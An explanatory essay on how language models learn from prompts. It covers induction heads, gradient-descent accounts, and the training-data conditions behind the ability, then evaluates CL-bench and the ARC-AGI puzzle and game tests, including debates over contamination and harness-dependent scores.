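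The first mechanism continues a pattern from earlier in the text. A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes pairs of heads in different layers that work together. If a report mentions "Okafor Ltd" and the name "Okafor" later comes up again, these heads raise the probability that the model predicts "Ltd" next.

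1. At each token, the first head records which token came just before it. The position of "Ltd" now carries the information that it followed "Okafor".
2. At the second "Okafor", the other head finds the position whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, which is "Ltd".
3. That head raises the probability of "Ltd" as the next token.

The second head in the pair is called an induction head. The procedure doesn't require "Okafor Ltd" to have appeared in the training data, so it works on new combinations of tokens as long as later text resembles earlier text. Olsson and colleagues argued that these heads account for much of learning from prompts, beyond literal copying. Their evidence for large models was mostly that the heads and the ability appear together, which doesn't show that one causes the other.

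Later work tested the cause directly in small models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off all the induction heads in language models that were predicting artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and a 3-billion-weight model got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference. The larger model may have had another way to do part of the task. Induction heads are also well suited to the token patterns in these sequences, so the experiment doesn't show that the same heads are responsible for learning to translate or to use a new programming interface.

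The second mechanism fits a rule to the examples. In the usual test, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, each sequence has its own hidden linear rule. The network receives inputs with their answers and has to predict the answer to a new input. Work by von Oswald and colleagues, which Byrnes cited in his argument about imitation, connects this with gradient descent. Take a linear rule whose coefficients all start at zero, and change them by one step of gradient descent on the examples. The rule's prediction is then

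step size × [answer 1 × (input 1 · new input) + answer 2 × (input 2 · new input) + …]

where the dot stands for multiplying two inputs together, a measure of how well they match. Suppose the hidden rule is "multiply by 3" and the prompt gives the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. With a step size of 0.2, the prediction for 4 is 0.2 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 12, which is correct.

An attention head computes sums of the same form, comparing the current token with earlier ones and adding up their contents in proportion to the match. A simplified attention layer can therefore produce the result of one step of gradient descent without changing the network's weights, and further layers can carry out further steps. One step usually isn't enough when there are several coefficients to find, but Mahankali and colleagues proved that it is the best a single layer of this simplified kind can do on such problems.

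There is good reason to doubt that large language models learn from prompts this way. The networks in these experiments were trained on only one type of number problem, and the neatest results are for simplified attention. Different methods can also make the same predictions, so matching predictions don't show which method a network uses. Akyürek and colleagues related what such networks do to ridge regression, a standard statistical technique, but ridge regression gives the same answers as the Bayesian mixture if the rules' coefficients follow a bell curve. Genewein and colleagues see no conflict between the Bayesian and gradient-based explanations, because a network could reach the Bayesian prediction through gradient-like steps. The experiments do establish that a frozen transformer can contain a learning procedure, a possibility that the critics' description of stored patterns leaves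 out.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) takes the parallel much further, treating attention as solving a regression problem over the tokens in the prompt, and pretraining as the same kind of process with the whole training collection as its prompt. This description isn't evidence about what a particular model has learned.

### Which training data produce the ability

If learning from prompts comes from the data, changing the data should create or remove it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues showed this in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) by training networks to recognize written characters. They varied how the characters were distributed over the training sequences and found three conditions that encouraged learning from earlier items in a sequence.

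| Property of the data | Example in text | Why it favors learning from context |
|---|---|---|
| Items come in clusters | A surname fills one novel and is absent from the next | An earlier use makes another use likely |
| Many items are rare | Thousands of surnames, most of them uncommon | The weights get little practice on each one |
| Meanings change | "She" refers to a different person in each story | The weights can't store an answer that varies |

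The reasons in the last column follow from the argument about the loss. A network can predict a common item with a fixed meaning from its weights alone, so reading the context helps only when an item is rare or its meaning changes. Huang and colleagues found that rare skills are slow to enter the weights, and the same rarity therefore encourages a model to learn how to pick things up from a prompt.

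In Chan and colleagues' first experiments, learning from context competed with learning stored in the weights, and no network managed both. Networks did manage both when a few items were very common and a great many were rare, as words are in ordinary language. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Singh and colleagues in which the ability to learn from context appeared during training and later faded. This can happen because the loss favors learning from context only as long as the network can't make the same predictions using what is stored in its weights.

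The design of the network matters too, though the evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues found that natural-looking data produced learning from context in transformers but not in recurrent networks. But recurrent networks did learn from context when Xie and colleagues trained them on their artificial language, and when Ortega and colleagues trained them on coin flips. So transformers may need less help from the data, but they aren't the only networks that can learn this way.

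Clustering may also help induction heads form by bringing related items closer together. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that these heads take longer to form when the training sequences are longer, and suggests that this closeness counteracts the delay.

The spread of the training tasks involves a trade-off. Azizian and Hasan separate two sources of error: failing to identify the task from the examples, and failing to predict well on tasks and sequences that weren't in training. They compare collections of tasks where extreme cases are almost absent with "heavy-tailed" collections, where they are uncommon but do occur. A value more than five units from the center turns up about once in 1.7 million draws under a standard bell curve, but about once in 65 under one common heavy-tailed curve.

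Heavy tails made it easier to identify an unusual task from the prompt. In the coin example, a network trained on every bias can move its estimate to 0.6, which a network trained on only two coins cannot do. But heavy tails made predictions on new tasks worse when training data were limited, because a small sample of tasks poorly represents a collection whose extreme members matter. More training tasks help, but slowly. In Azizian and Hasan's main result, the upper limit on the gap between the loss in training and the loss on new tasks shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks, so halving that limit takes four times as many tasks.

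Their experiments used randomly varying numerical processes rather than language, so they don't show how many unusual tasks a text collection should contain. They do suggest why training data might need both variety and quantity. On this account, the trillions of tokens that make pretraining look wasteful are needed partly to produce a model that can adapt to an uncommon prompt.

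## Do models learn new tasks from a prompt, or recognise old ones?

A model that improves with examples in its prompt may be using them to identify a task it already learned in training (task recognition) or to work out a task that training did not contain (task learning). Brown and colleagues left open which explained GPT-3's results. The answer matters for the critics' argument because a model that could only recognise tasks would depend on its developers for every new skill.

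A model that recognises a stored task from a few examples can easily seem to be learning it quickly. Picking one task out of a million takes about 20 bits of information, the equivalent of 20 yes-or-no answers, and a single example may supply several bits. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if the pretraining data are a mixture of hidden tasks, then under mild assumptions a model can learn those tasks efficiently from its prompt. They concluded that the model is identifying the task more than learning it. Their result covers only tasks in the training mixture, so it doesn't show what happens when the task is new.

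### Random, reversed and meaningless labels

Researchers can test whether a model is learning a new task or recognising an old one by altering the examples in its prompt. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a review for the model to label.

| Labels in the prompt | If the model only recognizes tasks | If the model only learns from the examples |
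|---|---|---|
| Random | Accuracy hardly falls, because the reviews and label names still reveal the task | Accuracy falls to chance, because there is no rule to find |
| Reversed ("negative" for every good review) | It gives the usual labels, which are wrong by the prompt's rule | It gives reversed labels |
| Meaningless ("foo" for good, "bar" for bad) | It guesses, because no stored task connects "foo" with praise | It uses "foo" and "bar" correctly |

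Early results suggested that models recognise old tasks. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mostly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format. When a model had no other way to know the possible labels, replacing them with random English words still worked significantly better than removing them. Models with extra training in learning from prompts relied even more on simple features such as the format.

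However, a model that can learn might also ignore random labels, so reversed labels are a better test. Suppose a model initially assigns a 99% probability to the labels having their usual meanings and 1% to the meanings being reversed, and assumes that 90% of labels follow whichever rule applies. If eight of 16 randomly labeled reviews fit each rule, the evidence cancels out and the probabilities should stay the same. Each reversed label, by contrast, multiplies the odds of the reversed rule by nine, so three of them should raise its probability from 1% to 88%.

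*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) ran that test on five model families, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, and found that the result depended on size. Small models ignored reversed labels and kept using the usual ones, while large models could follow the prompt. The ability to learn meaningless labels also appeared mainly in larger models. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them better at using meaningless labels, but it did even more to strengthen their reliance on labels' usual meanings.

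Models could follow the prompt and still keep their earlier preferences. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compares normal and reversed labels in two open model families, LLaMa and Falcon, over 100 runs for each combination of model and task. Where the models did better than guessing with normal labels, they usually did significantly worse with reversed ones, even with the largest number of examples tested. A system that learned only from the examples would do equally well with both.

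These experiments rule out the claim that large models only recognize tasks, but they require very little learning. There are only two consistent ways to pair two labels with good and bad reviews, so the prompt only has to supply one bit. The model still relies on its training to tell a good review from a bad one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* also tested a harder task, in which meaningless labels depended on a weighted sum of numbers, and large enough models could learn this too. In that task, the examples had to show where the boundary lay as well as which label belonged on each side.

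### How many tasks must training contain?

Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so researchers have studied small networks trained only on number problems, where they control every task. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) defined a task as a list of eight hidden coefficients. Each example had eight random inputs and an answer. To get the answer, they multiplied each input by its coefficient, added the results, and added some noise. A transformer read up to 16 examples of one task and had to predict each answer from the examples before it. The researchers varied the number of different tasks in training, up to about a million, and tested the networks on new tasks.

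This set-up lets us calculate what an ideal recognizer and an ideal learner would each predict. The recognizer averages only the training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt. The learner uses ridge regression, which allows any list of coefficients.

A version with one coefficient shows the difference. Suppose training contained only "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the prompt gives the pairs 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. With the same amount of noise as in the experiment, the recognizer puts nearly all its weight on "multiply by 2", because that rule fits the pairs better, and it predicts 8 for an input of 4. Ridge regression estimates the coefficient as 15/5.25, or 2.86, and predicts 11.4, close to the correct 12. With more examples, ridge regression's prediction would get closer to 12, but the recognizer would still predict 8. The two-coin predictor in the previous section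 had the same limitation.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the recognizer and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it began to do much better than the recognizer. Raventós and colleagues then trained the transformer more on each task without adding any tasks, and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, the extra training made the transformer more like the recognizer, while above it the transformer became more like ridge regression and solved new tasks about as well as any method could.

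That threshold is low compared with the number of possible tasks. It was very roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for problems with 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, so it about doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled. The number of tasks needed to cover the range of possible tasks closely would grow exponentially.

The result also complicates the argument that a lower loss favors learning from the prompt. When the training tasks are a fixed list, the recognizer has the lowest possible training loss because it uses the list, and a network that behaves like ridge regression has a higher loss. Yet networks trained on enough tasks learned the more general method, ridge regression. This is a counterexample to Sutton's view that nothing in gradient descent leads to a solution that generalizes well, at least for this simple kind of problem.

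### Why a network might learn more than its training requires

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) offers an explanation by studying the same problem with kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Unlike neural networks, kernel methods can't develop new internal features as they train, but they still learned to solve new tasks from a prompt.

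With little training data, the kernel methods used the average of the training tasks, regardless of the examples in the prompt. With more data, they learned something close to ridge regression, which worked on new tasks. According to the theory, with far more data they would switch to recognising the training tasks and again do worse on new ones.

Turnbull and Simon explained this by splitting the recognizer's formula into simple and complicated parts. The simple parts depend only on the average of the training tasks and their spread in each direction. The network learns these parts first, and they alone come close to ridge regression. The complicated parts depend on finer details, such as how often extreme tasks occur, and they shift predictions toward particular training tasks. In their account, a network that generalizes is "really just underfitting the memorizing solution", meaning it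 has not yet fitted its training data as closely as it could.

If so, the number of tasks matters only because a larger random sample usually resembles the full range more closely. Turnbull and Simon tested this with four tasks, each defined by three coefficients. They chose the coefficients to average zero and spread equally in every direction, which places the tasks at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. A network with fixed features trained on these tasks solved new ones almost perfectly, and it showed no sign of memorizing the original four even after a billion training sequences.

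Turnbull and Simon also trained transformers on 256 tasks, adjusting only the finer details of the task collection. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then began to memorize. Reducing the statistic that should trigger memorization delayed it, and removing that statistic kept the transformers generalizing throughout training.

This suggests that the ability to learn new tasks can be temporary, which fits Singh and colleagues' finding that learning from context can fade during training. Raventós and colleagues saw no such decline above their threshold, even when they trained small networks four times as long. The two results are compatible if memorization takes much longer with many tasks. They also suggest that repeating a small set of tasks could do more harm than repeating a large one, though neither group tested this on text.

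### Tasks outside the training range

The new tasks in those experiments came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) left part of the range of tasks out of training. Each task was a list of ten coefficients, scaled so that it was a point on a sphere. The training tasks all lay within a set angle of one fixed point. They covered half the sphere when the angle was 90° and all of it at 180°.

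Networks trained on a region narrower than about 120° solved new tasks inside that region well but did much worse on tasks outside it. Networks trained on wider regions did equally well everywhere, including on the side of the sphere opposite the center of the training region. When the answers were noisy, the threshold was about 135°. An ideal Bayesian predictor that assigned probability only to tasks in the training region could never settle on a task outside it, so the networks trained on wider regions did something that such a predictor can't.

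In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a region extending to 120° covers about 94% of it, and the networks filled in less than the angle might suggest. But the threshold was also near 120° in three dimensions, where the same region covers only 75%. Given only a few examples, the networks trained on narrow regions predicted tasks inside their region better than ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting such a rule.

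Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the size of the region they came from. Networks trained on too few tasks did badly on all new ones. Networks trained on more tasks from a narrow region could solve new tasks only in that region. To solve new tasks anywhere on the sphere, networks needed many training tasks from a wide region.

Ten coefficients are separate parts that a network can combine, and any task outside the training region is a weighted combination of tasks inside it. However, Goddard and colleagues describe work by Hill and colleagues in which the test tasks lay at right angles to all the training tasks. No combination of the training tasks could produce them, and the networks failed.

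But a model that has learned two kinds of function can't always combine them. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a transformer on sequences of points, each taken from either a straight line or a cosine wave. Given points from a new line or wave, the network identified which it was and predicted further points well. Given points from the sum of a line and a wave, it predicted well if one of them contributed most of the sum, but erratically if both contributed substantially.

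Choosing between known types of rule was much easier. In another experiment, the rules had 20 coefficients, of which either all or only two were nonzero. A network trained on both types learned new rules of each type from almost as few examples as a network trained on that type alone. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that such networks are good at selecting among the types of rule they trained on, but found little evidence that the networks generalize beyond those types.

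The network had a similar limit with waves of unusual frequency. The average frequency in training was 1, and about 100 of a billion training examples had frequencies below 0.01 or above 5. The network could handle fairly uncommon frequencies but failed on extreme ones.

A difference in training may explain why Goddard and colleagues saw combination succeed where Yadlowsky and colleagues saw it fail. In the sphere experiments, every training task involved adding up the effects of ten coefficients, the same operation that the new tasks required. The network trained on lines and waves had learned both parts but had never been trained to add them. If so, training has to teach models how to combine parts, as well as the parts themselves.

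Choosing the right training tasks may matter more than having a lot of them. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for the error of a simplified attention layer when the training and test tasks differ. A rough version of their measure of mismatch is

mismatch = sum over directions of [strength in the test tasks ÷ strength in the training tasks]

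where a direction is one way in which the coefficients can vary, and its strength is how much they vary that way. Suppose the training tasks have strengths of 1.5 and 0.5 in two directions. If the test tasks vary only in the first, with a strength of 2, the mismatch is 1.33. If they vary only in the second, it is 4. The full measure also allows for noise and for limited numbers of tasks and examples. In a two-layer transformer, it ranked different sets of test tasks by error almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The rough version achieved 0.96.

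When the test tasks lay mostly in directions that were weak in training, adding training tasks could increase the error. Matching the training tasks to the test tasks wasn't always best either. Letey and colleagues calculated that when there were few training tasks, it could be better to concentrate them in fewer directions than the test tasks used, so that the model learned those directions well.

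### From number problems to language

These experiments show that next-token prediction can produce a network that learns tasks absent from its training, and that the spread of the training tasks largely determines which new tasks it can learn. They don't show how far a language model's abilities extend. Raventós and colleagues pointed out that it isn't clear how to divide text into tasks or measure their variety, and without that nobody can say whether a language model is above or below such a threshold. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to train a version of their network that used tokens instead of continuous numbers, but couldn't get its loss to fall much.

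The networks also worked with a narrow range of tasks. Those that reached ridge regression had learned that every answer is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a new task only changed the weights. That is close to Chollet's description of a model that fetches a stored program and fills in the numbers. But here the stored program is a learning method that works for any weighted sum. Whether this counts as learning or recognition depends partly on whether "multiply by 3" is considered a new task or another case of a familiar one.

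It would also be a mistake to extrapolate from these results to models with trillions of weights, because the largest network that Raventós and colleagues trained had only 12 layers. Adding layers or width to small networks raised the number of training tasks needed, though extra width made no difference in larger ones. Language models could do worse than we would expect from these results, since real tasks vary in many more ways than tasks defined by eight or ten coefficients. They could also do better, because ordinary text constantly combines things that the training on lines and waves kept separate. For example, a single sentence in a legal contract may contain arithmetic, dates, definitions and exceptions.

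### Learning from a manual

A harder test is to give a language model a large body of new material and ask it to use it. In one such test, Gemini 1.5 translated Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. The model must have taken most of the vocabulary from the prompt. But looking up words and imitating example sentences is enough to translate quite a lot, so successful translation doesn't show that a model has learned the grammar from the explanations.

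Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a broader test called CL-bench, with 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks based on them. Experts spent about 20 hours on each set and its tasks. The material averages about 10,000 tokens and contains all the new information the tasks require. In about half the tasks, the model has to build on its solutions to earlier ones.

The experts used three kinds of material so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. They invented some of it, such as the legal system of an imaginary country, and altered some real material, for example by changing scientific definitions. The rest was very recent or highly specialized information that was unlikely to appear much in training data. As a check, Dou and colleagues gave a model the tasks without the material, and it solved fewer than 1% of them.

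At launch, they tested ten leading models from 2025. The averages below come from the scores they published for each model.

| Type of task | Example | Number of tasks | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply specialist knowledge | Decide cases under an invented country's laws | 663 | 17.9% | 25.3% |
| Follow a system of rules | Write code in a new programming language | 566 | 17.3% | 23.7% |
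| Carry out a procedure | Find a fault using a product manual | 471 | 18.5% | 23.8% |
| Discover patterns or run a simulation | Find a law in experimental data | 199 | 11.7% | 18.1% |
| All tasks | | 1,899 | 17.2% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.1 had the best overall score, and Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%. GPT-5.2 scored only 18.1% despite being newer. All of these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so we can't infer from their scores how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

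The low scores also partly reflect the strict marking. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of them. A model that had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would meet all 16.6 about 17% of the time, which matches the average score. The models may not have met 90% of the requirements, since real requirements aren't independent and some are much harder than others. But a model could learn most of the material and still score very low.

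In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the manual for an invented drone delivery system, and a user asked it to bypass the safety checks with a nonexistent command. The model had taken in some of the manual, and correctly refused to use the command because it wasn't listed there. But the safe plan it offered left out a required airspace request, as well as the drone's number and destination. It met two of the four requirements and got no credit.

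About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke format instructions, which is not a failure to learn the material. Errors in using the material were more common, with 55% of failed answers ignoring something relevant and 62% misapplying it. An answer could have more than one kind of error. More reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%, and models generally did worse as the material got longer.

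Performance also depended on the kind of learning required. GPT-5.1 solved more than 40% of the tasks on applying written laws and regulations, but most models solved fewer than 15% of those based on new mathematical systems. Discovering a pattern in data was also harder on average than applying a rule stated in the material. This matters for the comparison with Chollet's definition, because a learner that can only apply stated rules still depends on someone else to work them out.

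Dou and colleagues treated even the low scores as evidence of an early ability to learn from the prompt. In their view, the models took new knowledge from the material and applied their existing reasoning ability to it. This is reasonable, since the models could solve almost none of the tasks without the material. But the models were reasoning systems that worked through many steps before answering, so their results can't be credited to next-token prediction alone.

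### Combining familiar parts

Most of this evidence fits a position between pure recognition and learning from nothing. A model can learn a new task from its prompt if the task combines parts the model already knows in ways it has practiced. An invented legal system has new laws but still has courts, offenses and exceptions. A new programming language may use unfamiliar symbols for familiar operations. The failure on lines added to waves shows why practice in combining parts matters, and the scores on CL-bench show that even combinations of familiar parts can be difficult.

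People can too easily use this position to explain results after the fact, because they can almost always find something familiar in a task that a model solves and something unfamiliar in one that it fails. To make a prediction, researchers would have to specify the parts and the ways of combining them before the test. They can do this for coefficients on a sphere, but there is no agreed way to do it for language.

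People may not learn any differently. The players Dubey and colleagues tested also relied heavily on familiar parts when they played a new game. A student who has studied lines and waves separately may recognize their sum on a graph, but has also spent years adding other things together. The network had no such experience, so its failure doesn't show that people have a different kind of learning ability.

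People may still differ from models in how few examples they need, how freely they combine what they know, and how well they discover unstated rules. CL-bench's main results can't settle this because they compare models only with one another. A clearer difference is that a person can build on a new combination later, while a model with frozen weights can't once the prompt is gone.

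## How do models fare on puzzles and games they have not seen before?

CL-bench compares models with one another. The ARC tests, a series Chollet began in 2019, also allow comparisons with people, and the newest one measures how much experience each player needs. The tests use colored grids instead of words, so a solver gets less help from what it has read.

### What the solver sees

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of grids. A grid has up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colors. The first grid in a pair shows a pattern, and the second shows the same pattern after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

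In the first pair of an invented example, one grid is black with a blue cell near the top, and the other adds a blue line from that cell to the bottom edge. In the second pair, the cell is red and a grey block lies below it, and the red line stops just above the block. The new grid has a green cell, with a grey block off to one side. The solver must notice that the color doesn't matter, that lines run downwards, and that a block stops a line only if it is in the way. The answer is a green line from the cell to the bottom edge.

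ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format, but its puzzles combine several rules or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver must infer. In a harder version of the invented puzzle, a small mark in the corner might determine whether the lines run down or across. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the test as measuring whether a system can combine concepts it already has in new ways. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take on average about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second.

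ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games, so the solver no longer gets any examples of a correct answer.

| Test | What the solver sees | What the solver must work out |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Pairs of grids before and after a change | The rule behind the change |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same | Several interacting rules, or the meaning of symbols |
| ARC-AGI-3 | A grid that changes when the player acts | The controls, the rules and the goal |

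### From near zero to over 90%

While GPT models still scored 5% or less on ARC-AGI-1, other kinds of programs did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly updates a network's weights on the examples from the puzzle it is solving.

OpenAI's o3 was the first general language model to do well on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 75.7% in December 2024. It scored 87.5% in a run with 172 times as much computation, according to Chollet's announcement, cited in Willison (2024). OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the test's public practice puzzles. The version it later released scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to test results quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. On ARC-AGI-2, the released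 version scored no higher than 3% at either setting, and GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0%.

Models reached high scores on the second test, ARC-AGI-2, less than two years after its release. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results for five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five scored at least 97% on ARC-AGI-1 and at least 89% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% and 95.0%.

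The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has two explanations for these gains. One is that models began to reason at length before answering. In March 2026 the foundation wrote that "base" models still did poorly even on ARC-AGI-1, and concluded that they can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. It used "base" for any model that answers without adapting or reasoning first, which is broader than models that have only been pretrained. Reasoning models also get extra training, so the comparison doesn't show whether that training or the reasoning itself made the difference.

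The other explanation is that the models trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate and solve new puzzles in the ARC style, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, a hidden puzzle may be very close to one the model has trained on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both tests, whether or not developers intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3's reasoning, which included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC files use those numbers for those colors, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the color numbering.

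This is good evidence that Gemini's training included ARC data, which is unsurprising because the public puzzles have been online since 2019. It is much weaker evidence that Gemini was trained on millions of generated puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its 2025 contest, concludes more broadly that the coverage of models' training limits what they can reason about. *ARC-AGI-3* draws too sharp a contrast with people when it says their reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the subject. The players whom Dubey and colleagues tested reasoned much worse once the pictures stopped matching what they knew.

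A solver doesn't need language to do fairly well on ARC-AGI-1. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Hu and colleagues treated each grid as an image and trained a vision network from scratch on ARC data alone. With test-time training, it solved 60.4% of the puzzles. Language models' early failures may therefore be partly due to receiving the grids as strings of numbers. But the result also means that a system that can only do ARC puzzles can score well, so a high score is poor evidence of a general ability to learn.

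### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 partly to make this kind of practice less useful. It set up a small game studio that produced 135 games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game changes only in response to the player's actions. In one game the player finds a way through a maze while avoiding guards and patrols. In another the player clicks on controls that rotate colored parts and change their length.

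Nobody tells the player any of this. The standard prompt for models says only that they are playing a game and should try to win. The first level is easy and shows how the game responds to the player's actions. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far, so a player who passed the first level by luck will probably get stuck.

The designers allowed no letters, numbers, recognizable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". This removes many of the cues that Dubey and colleagues found so helpful to people, but leaves solid objects, gravity and characters that pursue goals. The designers also checked for overlap between games. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

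Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its own contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practicing on public examples should help less than it did with the earlier tests.

### How people did

Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a center in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, once each and without having seen it before. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all.

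ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the public games, which add up to 342 attempts. Players completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The hidden games are harder, so people may well have finished fewer of those. These figures don't fit the blogger Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90%.

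### How the score works

The score measures action efficiency. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the model took)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25%. The foundation squared the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions so that a model that tries everything until something works scores very little. A model that took 100 actions would score 1%, but in practice the foundation stops a model that has used five times the baseline, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

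Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the third, and then gets stuck. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 25%.

The score therefore doesn't measure the share of games won. A model could score 7.8% without finishing a single game, though Alberto took that score to mean that a model had solved fewer than one game in ten. A model that matched people on the first level of four of the 55 games and failed everywhere else would score about 0.5%.

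Only actions that affect the game count toward a model's score, so it can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the original baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, with each level's score capped at 100%. In April 2026, soon after launch, the foundation changed each level's baseline to the median of the players who had completed that level, and raised the cap to 115%. It changed the baseline because an early choice in at least one game could put the fewest possible moves out of reach, so a lucky player could set a baseline that others could not match. It raised the cap because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still have scored below 100%.

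| Model | Score at launch | Score in the April revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

An easier baseline can't lower a score, so GPT-5.4's small drop must have another cause, such as rounding or a new run. The baseline revision came five months before Astra and moved scores by about half a percentage point, so it explains little of the later gains. But it affects any claim that a model has beaten people, because the new baseline, the typical player who finishes a level, is easier to beat than the old one, the second-best of ten players.

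### Two scores for one model

Scores stayed low through the spring. GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 got 1.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the test came out.

On the same day, ARC Prize published a second result for Astra, 99.9%, from a different harness. With the Standard harness, the model receives the current state of the game and any notes it saved from earlier turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense the conversation when it gets long.

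| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's announcement put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2%, with a footnote about the harness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, objected that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. She also pointed out that Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

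Constantin is right about the comparison, but her title goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The handcrafted harnesses that the foundation warned about in the spring contained strategies for particular games and didn't help with others. The Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, supplies memory and contains no strategy for any game. It also raised the score across all 55 hidden games, which tricks for a few of them could not have done.

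A person who works out on turn 12 that the yellow block is a switch still remembers this on turn 13, along with the reasons for thinking so. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only what it wrote down, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people played under. The opposing view is that deciding what to remember is part of the ability being tested. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and it will publish both kinds of score from now on. In late October 2026, the news site EconoTimes was still reporting the same two figures for Astra.

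It is less clear why memory helps so much when the model's reasoning effort is set to none, since there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Keeping more of the conversation may matter more than keeping the reasoning. ARC Prize also didn't explain why Astra did worse with the Standard harness at low effort than with effort set to none.

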